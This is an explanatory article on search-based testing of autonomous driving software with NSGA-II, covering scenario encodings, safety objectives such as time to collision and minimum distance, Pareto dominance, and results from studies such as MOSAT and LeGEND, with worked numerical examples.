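# Using the NSGA-II genetic algorithm to find safety-critical test scenarios for self-driving software

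## Testing self-driving software by searching over simulated scenarios

NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II) is an optimisation method for problems with several goals. Engineers who test self-driving software use it to search for dangerous situations. They describe a traffic situation but leave a few details open, such as how fast the car drives or when a pedestrian steps out. The algorithm then varies those details in a simulator until the simulated car hits or nearly hits somebody. Treating test design as an optimisation problem is called search-based testing. The driving software, or the part of it that the engineers are checking, is the *system under test*, and the simulated car that it drives or assists is the *ego vehicle*.

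### Why engineers simulate, and why they search

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a road. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) deals with a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians in poor visibility, and a physical test of that system requires a person or an animal to cross the road in front of an approaching car. Ordinary test driving, meanwhile, rarely produces dangerous moments. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites an estimate that a highly automated car would need at least 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate its safety with respect to fatal accidents. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls validation by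 distance uneconomic for higher levels of automation and proposes deliberately varying the driving situations instead. European Union rules that took effect in August 2022 also require a minimum set of traffic scenarios, where these are relevant to the conditions the system is built for, according to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023).

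A simulator removes the danger, but engineers still have to choose which situations to simulate. They can pick them by hand, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues argue that hand-picked tests are unlikely to expose faults the engineers did not already suspect. Engineers can also use recordings of real drives, though Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) point out in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* that these contain plenty of standard traffic and few situations that are demanding for the system.

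For a very small problem, it is nearly possible to test every scenario. Three open details with 25 values each give 15,625 combinations. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) ran such a grid once as a reference in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, and it took either 43 or 87 hours (the paper gives both figures). Each further detail multiplies the number of combinations by 25. The pedestrian-warning study had five open details and needed about two minutes per simulation, so a grid of the same fineness would have had 9.8 million points and taken roughly 37 years to run on one machine.

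Even a fine grid can miss outliers and fluctuations in a system's behaviour. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments in which Mori and others tested a neural network for perception on a grid and used the results to predict what would happen between the grid points. Because of such outliers and fluctuations, the predictions stopped improving once the grid reached a certain fineness.

### Scenarios with open parameters

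Engineers need a precise way to describe a situation while leaving some of its details open. The usual terms come from Menzel and colleagues, who separate three levels of description. A *functional scenario* is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "a car follows a truck on the right lane of a motorway, in a curve". A *logical scenario* turns the sentence into parameters and gives each a permitted range. A *concrete scenario* fixes every parameter at one value, and a simulator can run only this kind. Later authors added a fourth, machine-readable level between the functional and the logical, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses all four. The search described here needs only the logical and concrete levels, since it starts from one logical scenario and returns concrete ones.

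Hauer and Holzmüller express the logical scenario in a form that an optimiser can use, consisting of some fixed information, a list of variables, and an interval for each variable. The product of the intervals, I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ, is an n-dimensional box, and each point in the box is one concrete scenario. A parameter that the algorithm may change is called a *search variable*.

The valet parking study by Sorokin and colleagues makes a good running example because its box has only three sides. In automated valet parking the driver gets out at a drop-off zone and the car finds its own way to a parking space. The software in the study combines a lidar-based object detector with a planner, which computes a path to a free space, and a component that follows the path. The functional scenario is easy to picture: as the car drives to its space, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle on the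 right and crosses in front of it. The search variables are:

- the speed of the car, from 0.3 to 3 m/s
- the speed of the pedestrian, from 0.5 to 2 m/s
- the time at which the pedestrian starts to walk, from 0 to 5 s

The top car speed is just under 11 km/h, close to the 10 km/h limit that, according to Esen and Liao, many European countries set for parking areas. The first variable sets only the car's maximum speed, and the software under test can brake below it, so the car's behavior when it meets the pedestrian is an outcome of the simulation.

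### Once round the loop

The algorithm might begin with the point (1.8, 1.2, 2.5), which represents a car moving at up to 1.8 m/s and a pedestrian who sets off at 1.2 m/s after 2.5 seconds. The simulator, which in this study is a commercial product called Prescan, runs the scenario with the parking software driving the car and records the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian over time. Each run is one *evaluation*, and testers measure their search budget in evaluations.

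A short program then reads the recorded traces and computes the *objectives*, numbers that measure how close the scene came to a particular kind of danger. (Much of the literature calls them fitness functions.) The valet parking study uses two objectives, which measure how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment. Speed is included because closeness alone means little in a car park. Under the safety goal that Esen and Liao set for a valet parking system at the supplier DENSO, contact is not a violation if the car is standing still.

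The next step is to apply the *test oracle*, the rule that determines whether the scene counts as a failure. The algorithm then uses the objective values of the scenarios tried so far to choose new points in the box for the simulator to run. NSGA-II does this in batches, breeding new scenarios from the better earlier ones. Hauer and Holzmüller list three usual reasons to stop: the search finds nothing better, it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or the computing time runs out.

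The scenarios a search finds depend on the software being tested as much as on the traffic. Hauer and Holzmüller warn that a concrete scenario that exposes a fault in one system can be useless for testing a slightly different one. They would rather testers keep the logical scenario and its objectives, and repeat the search for each new version.

### What the objectives are for, and what the oracle is for

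Sorokin and colleagues write the whole problem down as a tuple. Leaving aside a last entry for the tester's goal, it has four parts:

- S, the system under test
- D, the search domain, here [0.3, 3] × [0.5, 2] × [0, 5]
- F, the objectives, a function that assigns to each point x in D a list of m numbers (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x))
- O, the oracle, a function that turns those m numbers into 1 (fail) or 0 (pass)

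The *failure region* is then the set of all x in D for which O(F(x)) = 1. Nobody knows it in advance.

The objective F and the oracle O serve different purposes, though many studies base both on the same measurements. In a lane-keeping example in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the objective is the car's largest distance from the centre line and the oracle is a threshold on that distance. The search uses the graded values of F to choose which scenarios to explore further. With only pass/fail results, it could not distinguish a scenario in which the car missed a pedestrian by ten centimetres from one in which it missed by ten metres, so it would have no basis for focusing on scenarios similar to the first. The tester uses O to decide whether the car passed. ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on the safety of driving functions, defines a test case as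 a scenario together with pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains.

To pass a test in the valet parking study, the car must keep a minimum distance from people and objects whenever it drives faster than some threshold. The study measures this with two objectives, both of which the algorithm minimises. The first, f₁, combines the gap ahead and the gap to the side into a single score, which is not in metres. The score is lower, meaning more dangerous, when the pedestrian is in front of the car. The second, f₂, is the negative of the speed, so −2 stands for 2 m/s. The loosest of the study's three oracles reports a failure when f₁ < −0.7 and f₂ < −1, and the strictest when f₁ < −0.9 and f₂ < −2.

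Plain NSGA-II searches using only the objectives, so changing the failure thresholds affects how many failures are counted afterwards but not the search itself. The best scenarios by the objectives also need not be failures. For that reason, Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) gave the verdict its own component in *OpenSBT*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of testing. In their pedestrian example, the search minimises the car's distance to the pedestrian and maximises the car's speed, while the verdict is "failure" only if the distance reaches zero with the car still moving.

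### Dominance and the Pareto front

Scenarios are easy to rank on one objective, but with two, one scenario may be closer and another faster. The algorithm therefore compares scenarios by *dominance*. When every objective is to be minimised, scenario x dominates scenario x′ if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x′) for every objective i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(x′) for at least one objective j. In other words, x is at least as dangerous as x′ on every objective and more dangerous on at least one.

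The three scenarios below use invented numbers, in metres and metres per second. The oracle, also invented, records a failure when the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian at more than 1.2 m/s.

| Scenario | Closest distance | Car speed at that moment | Dominated? | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s | no | fail |
| B | 0.2 m | 1.0 m/s | no | pass |
| C | 0.8 m | 1.5 m/s | yes, by A | fail |

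A is both closer and faster than C, so it dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B is closer and A is faster. B does not dominate C either, because C is faster. A and B are therefore undominated, and their pairs of objective values form the *Pareto front* of this set. An algorithm that searches for the Pareto front would keep A and B if it could keep only two of the three.

However, the failures are A and C, so the front contains a harmless scenario and leaves out a harmful one. This can happen even when the search works correctly, because dominance compares scenarios with each other, while the oracle compares each scenario with a fixed standard.

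How much this matters depends on the tester's goal. Hauer and Holzmüller want to find the worst case, and they do not need C for that. They argue that if the system stays within safe limits even in the worst case, one may assume that it does so everywhere else in the logical scenario. This assumption requires finding the true worst case, however, and Schütt and colleagues note that optimisation methods cannot be sure of doing so. A search that finds no failure is therefore some evidence of safety, but far from proof. Sorokin and colleagues want to find everywhere in the box that the software fails, since failures in different parts may have different causes, so losing C matters for their purpose.

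Whatever its aim, a guided search has to beat *random search*, which draws points from the box at random, with the same number of evaluations, and ignores earlier results. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe random search as the typical baseline in this field. In the valet parking study, NSGA-II and random search each had 2,000 evaluations per run, and the experimenters repeated every run ten times because both methods depend on chance. Random search is a stronger baseline than it sounds. If failures fill one per cent of the box, 2,000 random draws will find about twenty of them, scattered over the whole failure region, and nobody has to design an objective.

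### Early history

Searching over simulated scenarios predates the current wave of self-driving cars. According to Hauer and Holzmüller, Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener did the first research of this kind on driving functions, testing a parking assistant in 2003 and a brake assistant in 2005. Wegener worked at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Their method was evolutionary, like NSGA-II, but it gave each parking manoeuvre a single score for quality. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (2004), Bühler and Wegener compared a score based on area with one based on distance and found that the search converged faster with the area score. A longer paper, *Evolutionary functional testing* (2008), presented two automotive case studies and, for one of them, compared the method with tests chosen by hand and at random.

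Deb, Pratap, Agarwal and Meyarivan published NSGA-II in 2002 as a general optimisation method. In 2016, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues applied it with three objectives to their pedestrian-warning system, a form of driver assistance, and used neural networks to predict the results of some simulations instead of running them.

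## Turning a traffic scenario into a list of numbers

A genetic algorithm such as NSGA-II makes new scenarios from existing ones with two operations on lists. *Crossover* mixes the entries of two scenarios' lists, and *mutation* randomly changes one or more entries in a single list. Engineers therefore have to decide what the lists hold before a search can start. This choice, called the *encoding*, determines which scenarios the search can reach. It also affects how often crossover turns two realistic scenarios into an impossible one, such as a scene with two cars in the same spot.

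### A fixed list of numbers

The valet parking scenario needs only three numbers: car speed, pedestrian speed and start time. OpenSBT, the toolkit by Sorokin and colleagues, takes scenarios in this form, with a range for each parameter. In the simplest kind of crossover, the parents (1.8, 1.2, 2.5) and (0.9, 1.6, 4.0) swap everything after the first number and produce (1.8, 1.6, 4.0) and (0.9, 1.2, 2.5). For real numbers, NSGA-II normally blends the parents' values instead. Mutation might change a car speed of 2.9 m/s to 3.2 m/s, which is outside the permitted range.

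The three usual ways to repair an out-of-range value are clamping, re-sampling and rejection. Clamping moves the value to the nearest limit, here 3.0 m/s. Re-sampling draws a new value from the range, and rejection discards the child so that the algorithm has to generate another. Clamping takes the least computation, but it concentrates scenarios at the limits of the ranges. That does little harm if the dangerous scenarios are there, as they may be for the fastest cars, but otherwise it makes the scenarios less varied.

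Range checks can't enforce rules that involve two entries at once. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two cars that start in the same lane, one at a position between 0 and 5 and the other between 5 and 10. Cars at 4 metres and 6 metres are both within range, but they would overlap, and the simulation would begin with a crash. This wastes an evaluation. If one of the cars is the ego vehicle, the scenario also gets a perfect score on any objective that rewards closeness, so the algorithm will keep it and breed from it.

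Tang and colleagues handle this by using conservative default ranges when the proposed ones are not valid. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repairs the scenario itself. If two road users start less than a lane's width apart, a program pushes them apart along the line between them and then clamps the result. The paper's search follows gradients and does not breed scenarios, but the same repair would work after crossover.

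### A road as a list of points

The difficulty for lane-keeping software lies in the shape of the road. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues organised a competition, reported in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), in which six test generators had to produce roads that would make a driving program leave its lane. Each road was a sequence of points on a flat map, 200 metres by 200 metres, which the organisers' software joined with smooth curves (cubic splines). A valid road had to stay on the map, avoid overly sharp turns and never cross itself.

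Crossover breaks these rules easily. Suppose one parent is a straight road running east through (20, 100), (60, 100), (100, 100), (140, 100) and (180, 100), and the other is a straight road running south through (80, 190), (80, 165), (80, 140), (80, 115) and (80, 90). A child with the first three points of the eastbound road and the last two of the southbound road goes east to (100, 100), doubles back to (80, 115), then runs south across its own earlier stretch. Mutation does less damage because moving one point bends the road only near that point, though a large move can still create a hairpin or push the road off the map.

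The competition's usual remedy was rejection. Its cost shows in the averages for one of the two driving programs, BeamNG.AI, with three hours per run:

| Tool | Roads generated | Valid | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278.2 | 95.7% | 43.3 |
| RIGAA | 322.7 | 94.6% | 30.3 |
| WOGAN | 735.5 | 54.2% | 22.8 |
| EvoMBT | 294.8 | 100% | 13.5 |
| RoadSign | 224.3 | 97.9% | 1.8 |
| Spirale | 428.5 | 79.5% | 0.8 |

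The geometry check rejected nearly half of WOGAN's roads and none of EvoMBT's, but WOGAN still found more failures. Checking a road's geometry takes far less time than simulating a drive, so many rejections do little harm if a tool produces roads quickly. On the other driving program, a neural network called DAVE-2, WOGAN found fewer failures than EvoMBT, averaging 0.4 against 1.4.

A different encoding can prevent some of the damage. CRAG, the winner, describes a road by the lengths and curvatures of its pieces rather than by map coordinates. Each piece begins where the last one ended, so a child of two such roads has no jump at the join, and a limit on the curvature values rules out sharp turns. The road can still cross itself or run off the map. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* does not separate the effect of the encoding from that of the rest of CRAG's method. However, *Diversity-guided Search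 Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024), which uses a related description of the road, also found a substantial drop in invalid tests.

### Other cars as sequences of manoeuvres

A speed and a start time are nearly enough to describe a pedestrian who crosses the road once. Another car can accelerate, change lane and brake within a few seconds, so a single speed is not enough to describe it. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each surrounding car two rows of entries. One row holds the car's speed in each second of the scenario, and the other holds its action in that second: go straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane.

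The crossover operator swaps whole cars between two scenarios. This keeps each car's sequence intact, but a swapped-in car may start on top of an existing one. If a car's path meets the ego vehicle's path but the two arrive at different times, mutation speeds the car up or slows it down by 1 m/s to bring their arrival times closer. If the paths never meet, mutation changes the car's speed or action in one randomly chosen second.

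Liang and colleagues use a coarser scheme for one of the methods they compare. Each road user has ten actions, and crossover cuts two lists at one point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. The later actions may then no longer suit the car's position. For example, a "change left" that was safe from the right-hand lane can send a car off the road if the new earlier actions have already moved it to the left. Mutation replaces the scenario with a new random one, which keeps every value within its range but discards any improvements the search had made to that scenario.

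### MOSAT

*MOSAT* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a multi-objective genetic search on lists of this kind. The basic entry is an atomic manoeuvre, such as accelerating or changing lane. The search also uses *motif patterns*, which are ready-made sequences of manoeuvres likely to challenge the driving software.

To see why a motif might help, suppose the dangerous sequence is to overtake, cut in and brake hard, and a car has seven possible actions at each step. Three random draws produce that sequence once in 343 attempts on average. Mutation could build it one action at a time, but overtaking without cutting in may be no more dangerous than ordinary driving, so selection wouldn't favor the half-finished version. A motif inserts all three actions at once. Chen and colleagues describe MOSAT's mutations as several single changes grouped together.

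Tang and colleagues discuss or reuse several objectives that they credit to MOSAT. One is the minimal time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would collide if both kept moving as they were. Another counts how often the ego vehicle's acceleration changes markedly, which suggests that the other cars are forcing it to react. A diversity objective rewards scenarios that differ from the rest.

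Tian and colleagues tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They also wanted to test it over long drives, so they ran several searches in parallel and had Apollo drive in the simulator through a scenario from one search, then a scenario from another. *MOSAT* (2022) reports 11 distinct types of safety violation, six more than earlier techniques found on the same road.

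Later experiments broadly support that ranking, but with a smaller gap. Chen and colleagues ran MOSAT on Apollo again, on a straight road, and compared it with their own method and *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a genetic search over manoeuvres published two years before MOSAT. MOSAT found 10 types of collision, AV-Fuzzer found 6 and the new method found up to 12. In 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer's search, they found that most of the collisions were of one type, because the algorithm kept breeding from a small group of similar scenarios in which the cars were already close.

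The version of MOSAT that Liang and colleagues built with NSGA-II is a weaker guide to the original. Its two objectives are diversity and whether a violation occurred, scored as yes or no. A near miss and an uneventful drive therefore get the same safety score, and the safety objective gives the search no guidance until it finds a violation by chance. Liang and colleagues report that their method beats the three methods they compare it with, including this one, but that is weak evidence that it would beat a version of MOSAT that uses time to collision.

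*PAFOT* (2024) makes a more basic criticism of the encoding used in AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT. It argues that both spend a considerable part of the search on manoeuvres far from the ego vehicle, just to find driving patterns that bring the other cars near it. PAFOT's position-based encoding is meant to avoid this.

### How fast the space grows

On a grid with 25 values per variable, the valet parking study's 2,000 evaluations would cover 13 per cent of the points for three variables, but only 0.02 per cent for five. Manoeuvre lists allow many more combinations. With ten steps and seven possible actions at each step, there are about 282 million lists for one car and about 8 × 10¹⁶ pairs of lists for two.

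Starting positions alone can produce too many combinations to test. Liang and colleagues give the example of Town04, a map in the CARLA driving simulator with 372 places where a vehicle can start. The ego vehicle can take any of the 372, the next car any of the remaining 371, and so on. With five other cars, there are 2.545 × 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, not counting differences in speed.

These counts overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many of the lists lead to nearly the same scene. If a car stays 200 metres behind the ego vehicle, its ten manoeuvres hardly matter. An encoding can therefore leave out detail. *DynNPC* (2024) stores only a driving strategy for each surrounding car (yielding, adversarial or overtaking), and software works out the car's path while the simulation runs. The genetic search then has three options per car instead of the millions in a ten-step list, but it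 no longer controls the exact path.

### Drawing the first population

The search needs an initial set of scenarios to breed from. The simplest way to get them is to draw every entry at random from its range, as Tang and colleagues do. But with a small population, random draws leave gaps. For five scenarios with randomly drawn car speeds, the chance that each fifth of the speed range contains one speed is 5!/5⁵, or just under 4 per cent.

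*Latin hypercube sampling* removes such gaps for each variable taken alone. To draw n scenarios, the sampler cuts every range into n equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles the values of each variable separately before combining them. For five valet parking scenarios, the slices are 0.54 m/s wide for the car, 0.3 m/s for the pedestrian and 1 second for the start time. One possible result, with the midpoint of each slice for simplicity (the sampler normally picks a random value inside it), is:

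| Scenario | Car speed (m/s) | Pedestrian speed (m/s) | Start time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.55 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

Each column contains every slice exactly once, but the combinations of slices are left to chance. The slices divide the box into 125 cells, and the sample has points in only five of them. The shuffle could pair the slowest car with the slowest pedestrian, the next slowest car with the next slowest pedestrian, and so on. Then no scenario in the first population would have a fast car and a slow pedestrian.

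Liang and colleagues spread their starting scenarios by distance instead. Their program draws a batch of random candidates, measures each one's distance from its nearest neighbour among the scenarios already run, and picks the candidate with the largest distance. This takes combinations into account, but it needs a sensible measure of distance, which is not obvious for actions such as "brake" and "change left".

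Testers can also start from scenarios they already have. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) lets users write the starting scenarios by hand or generate them with a script that sets, for example, the town and the route length.

### Who writes the template

All of these encodings depend on a predefined template. Someone, usually an engineer, has already decided what the scene contains, such as one pedestrian or two cars on a straight road, and has set the range of each number.

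LeGEND uses a language model, GPT-4, for much of this work. It starts from 20 official reports of road accidents in the United States between 2005 and 2007. The model first extracts the road layout and the sequence of events into a short structured list of who did what to whom. It then turns that list into a logical scenario, with a starting state for each car, a series of actions and a range for each open parameter. The car that contributed least to the accident becomes the ego vehicle, so Apollo has to respond to the other cars' behaviour.

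A multi-objective genetic search then fills in the template's numbers. It favours scenarios in which the ego vehicle gets close to other cars and its acceleration changes often, and it also favours scenarios that differ from one another. Crossover swaps whole cars between scenarios, along with their starting positions and manoeuvres, and mutation keeps values within the template's ranges.

Tang and colleagues gave LeGEND, AV-Fuzzer and a random generator 1,400 simulations each and sorted the collisions by what the vehicles did beforehand. AV-Fuzzer found by far the most, 297, but they fell into only 4 types. LeGEND found 96 of 11 types, and the random generator 64 of 2 types. (AV-Fuzzer's 4 types here and 6 in the later study by Chen and colleagues are a reminder that a "type" is not a fixed unit, so counts from different studies do not compare well.)

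It is less clear how much of LeGEND's lead comes from the language model. AV-Fuzzer worked on one fixed road with a fixed number of cars, while LeGEND had templates from 20 accidents on several kinds of road. Twenty templates written by an engineer might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this. It did show that the way the model is used matters. When Tang and colleagues had it write the logical scenario from the report without the structured list in between, the search found 2 types instead of 11. Some of those templates lacked a manoeuvre that the crash depended on. Even with the list, the parameter ranges were less accurate than the sequence of events, according to ten graduate students who checked five of the conversions.

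Accident reports are also biased towards the mistakes of human drivers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, cite a figure that more than 55 per cent of crashes have causes not relevant to driving software, such as alcohol or fatigue. Their system, LEADE, writes templates from videos of ordinary traffic without accidents, using a model that can interpret images. It then searches for versions of the same scene in which Apollo behaves differently from the human driver, and checks whether a failure persists when the other road users' paths vary.

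In one example from Tian, Han and colleagues, a human driver overtakes a very slow car without trouble. Apollo mistakes the slow car for a stationary one and plans to go round it, but the gap keeps changing. Apollo hesitates behind the car for a long time and finally hits it. No accident report would have suggested this slow-car template, because human drivers had no accident. LEADE exposed 10 types of violation, 7 of which they describe as new.

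Searches can also produce varied scenarios without language models. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the search that starts from random scenarios and looks first for crossing paths, then for collisions, found 14 types of collision on Apollo without restrictions on the road, compared with 11 for LeGEND.

The search cannot find a danger that the template excludes, whoever writes it. However long the valet parking search runs, it will never try a pedestrian who comes from the left, two pedestrians, or one who turns back halfway. Adding an objective that rewards diversity does not help because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it only spreads the scenarios out within the same limits. A wider template can reveal other failures. Most templates contain a single ego vehicle, but Cheng and colleagues' template allows several. When they let the same driving software control three cars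 at once, the cars blocked one another and none could move.

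## Safety objectives and the conflicts between them

Each NSGA-II objective reduces a recorded simulation to one number and discards most of the information about what happened. If it discards details needed to judge danger, the search produces many scenarios that score well but aren't dangerous.

### Five common objectives

An invented example shows how testers compute the usual measures. A car drives at 10 m/s toward a pedestrian standing in the road and begins to brake after one second. Its deceleration rises steadily to 8 m/s² over the next half second and stays there until the car stops.

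| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Car speed (m/s) | Time to collision (s) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 8 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

*Minimum distance* is the smallest gap during a simulation of length T, or D_min = min D(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, where D(t) is the gap at time t. Here it is 1.3 m. The measure ignores speed, so a car that passes a pedestrian at 50 km/h with 1.3 m to spare gets the same value. It also ignores when the smallest gap occurs. If that is at the very start, the gap reflects only where the tester placed the road users, because the driving software has had no time to affect it. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses a language model to adjust scenarios to provoke a crash, and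 the model's instructions rule out changes that put the smallest gap at the beginning or end of the run.

*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car doing 15 m/s that is 20 m behind a car doing 10 m/s has a time to collision of 20 / (15 − 10) = 4 seconds. Testers normally use the smallest value during the run as the objective, and in the table this is 0.58 s. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it is still the most used one. Its advantage over distance, according to *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), is that it accounts for velocities as well as positions and so measures future risk.

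Time to collision is a poor measure of danger when the closing speed is near zero. Suppose two cars are driving at about 30 m/s, 2 m apart. If the rear car is 0.1 m/s faster, the time to collision is 20 seconds, which seems safe, and if the speeds are equal it is infinite. Yet the rear car could hardly avoid a crash if the front one braked hard.

Junctions cause a different problem, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. In general, time to collision is the shortest time after which the two predicted positions coincide, and it is infinite if they never do. For example, a car 20 m from a crossing point and moving at 10 m/s arrives after 2.0 seconds, while a pedestrian 3 m from the same point and walking at 1.2 m/s arrives after 2.5. If the software treats both as points, their positions never coincide and the time to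 collision is infinite, even though they come within 0.6 m of each other and a real car is wide enough to hit the pedestrian. Infinite values also can't be used in a search to rank such scenarios by how close they are to a crash.

One remedy is to model the road users as having a size. Another is to use the *distance of closest encounter*, the smallest gap that would occur if the road users kept their current speeds and directions, which is 0.6 m here. Westhofen and colleagues also list versions that measure how long the danger lasts, since the minimum reflects only the worst instant. In the braking example, the time to collision stays below one second for about 1.3 seconds.

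*Speed at the closest moment*, the second valet parking objective, is the ego vehicle's speed when D(t) is smallest. It needs to be paired with a distance objective, because on its own it gives an excellent score to a car that passes a pedestrian 30 m away at full speed. Even the two together can miss a violation. Suppose the car must stay at least 2.5 m from people whenever it is driving faster than 3 m/s. The car in the table breaks this rule at 2.0 seconds, when it is 2.3 m away and moving at 4 m/s. But it is closest half a second later, when it has stopped, so the objective values are 1.3 m and 0 m/s, which don't break the rule. The valet parking study by Sorokin and colleagues uses a safety requirement of this form, so its objectives can miss violations in the same way.

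*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the car's speed at the time of collision and records −1 if there is no collision. A fast but distant car therefore no longer scores well. But every miss gets the same value, as with a pass/fail result, so the search needs another measure to guide it towards a collision.

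The *deceleration rate to avoid a collision* is how hard the car must brake to avoid hitting what is ahead. It equals v² / (2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) uses it together with time to collision, which makes sense because two situations with the same time to collision can require different braking. A car closing at 10 m/s from 20 m and one closing at 20 m/s from 40 m both have two seconds left, but the first needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² and the second at 5 m/s².

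*Jerk* is the rate at which the car's actual acceleration changes. A car that goes from no braking to 8 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of magnitude 16 m/s³. A sudden reaction often means that the software detected a danger late. But jerk can also be high when nobody is in danger, as when a car brakes sharply for a plastic bag, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian produces no jerk in response.

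The remaining measure, *distance from earlier tests*, scores a scenario x by how much it differs from the scenarios in an archive A, regardless of danger. The score is usually the distance to the nearest one, min ‖x − a‖ over all a in A. Sorokin and colleagues added an objective of this type to one version of their search. For the valet parking variables, a tester would first rescale each range to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise the start time, which has the widest range, would affect the distance most. If the archive holds (1.5, 1.1, 2.0) and (0.9, 1.6, 4.0), the scenario (1.8, 1.2, 2.5) is 0.16 from the first and 0.52 from the second after rescaling, so its score is 0.16. The measure's weakness is that different settings can produce the same uneventful drive. A pedestrian who sets off long after the car has gone is safe at any walking speed, but a scenario with a new walking speed still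 scores higher than a repeat of an earlier one.

### The pedestrian-warning system

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues combined three of these ideas in their 2016 study. The study's camera system divides the road ahead into three areas and should show a red, orange or yellow alert, depending on which area the pedestrian is in. The red area, called the acute warning area, is a rectangle in front of the car, 60 to 168 m long depending on the car's speed.

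The search has five variables:

- the car's speed, from 3.5 to 90 km/h
- how far ahead of the car the pedestrian starts, from 20 to 85 m
- how far to the side the pedestrian starts, from 2 to 15 m
- the direction in which the pedestrian walks, from 40° to 160°
- the pedestrian's speed, from 3.5 to 18 km/h

The car and the pedestrian both keep a constant speed. Weather, light and the shape of the road strongly affect a camera's performance, but the engineers could only change them by hand in the simulator, so they stayed fixed during the search.

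The algorithm minimises three objectives: the minimum distance between the pedestrian and the car, the minimum distance between the pedestrian and the acute warning area (zero if the pedestrian enters it), and the minimum time to collision. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose these after talking with engineers, who considered it most critical to detect pedestrians who are close to the car and likely to be hit.

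They give two reasons for not adding the three objectives into one score. Time and distance are different concepts, so their sum has no clear meaning. Engineers also want to see several combinations of critical factors, such as a pedestrian right at the edge of the camera's view, while a search with one score returns a single best test.

The first reason matters in practice. Suppose one scenario has a minimum distance of 2 m and a time to collision of 1.5 s, and another has 1 m and 3 s. Adding the numbers gives 3.5 and 4, so the first looks more dangerous. If distance is measured in centimetres, the sums are 201.5 and 103, so the second looks more dangerous. Dominance doesn't depend on the units, because it compares distances only with distances and times only with times. A tester can rescale the objectives before adding them, but someone then has to decide how many metres are equivalent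 to one second. The second reason is a little overstated, since a genetic search with one score also produces a population of scenarios, but nothing in the score keeps them from being nearly identical.

### What a weighted sum misses

Rescaling and careful weights still leave a problem. Suppose f₁ measures how far the car stayed from the pedestrian and f₂ how slowly it was going, both scaled from 0 (most dangerous) to 1. The search has found three scenarios:

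- (0, 1), in which the car touches the pedestrian while barely moving
- (0.6, 0.6), in which it passes fairly close and fairly fast
- (1, 0), in which it drives by at top speed, far away

None dominates another. A weighted sum gives f₁ the weight w and f₂ the weight 1 − w, and selects the scenario with the lowest total:

| w | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
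| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The middle scenario totals 0.6 for every weight w. The other two total 1 − w and w, and one of those is always 0.5 or less, so the middle scenario never has the lowest total. If the oracle reports a failure when both values are below 0.7, the middle scenario is the only failure of the three, and a tester who tries every weighting will still get one of the two harmless scenarios each time.

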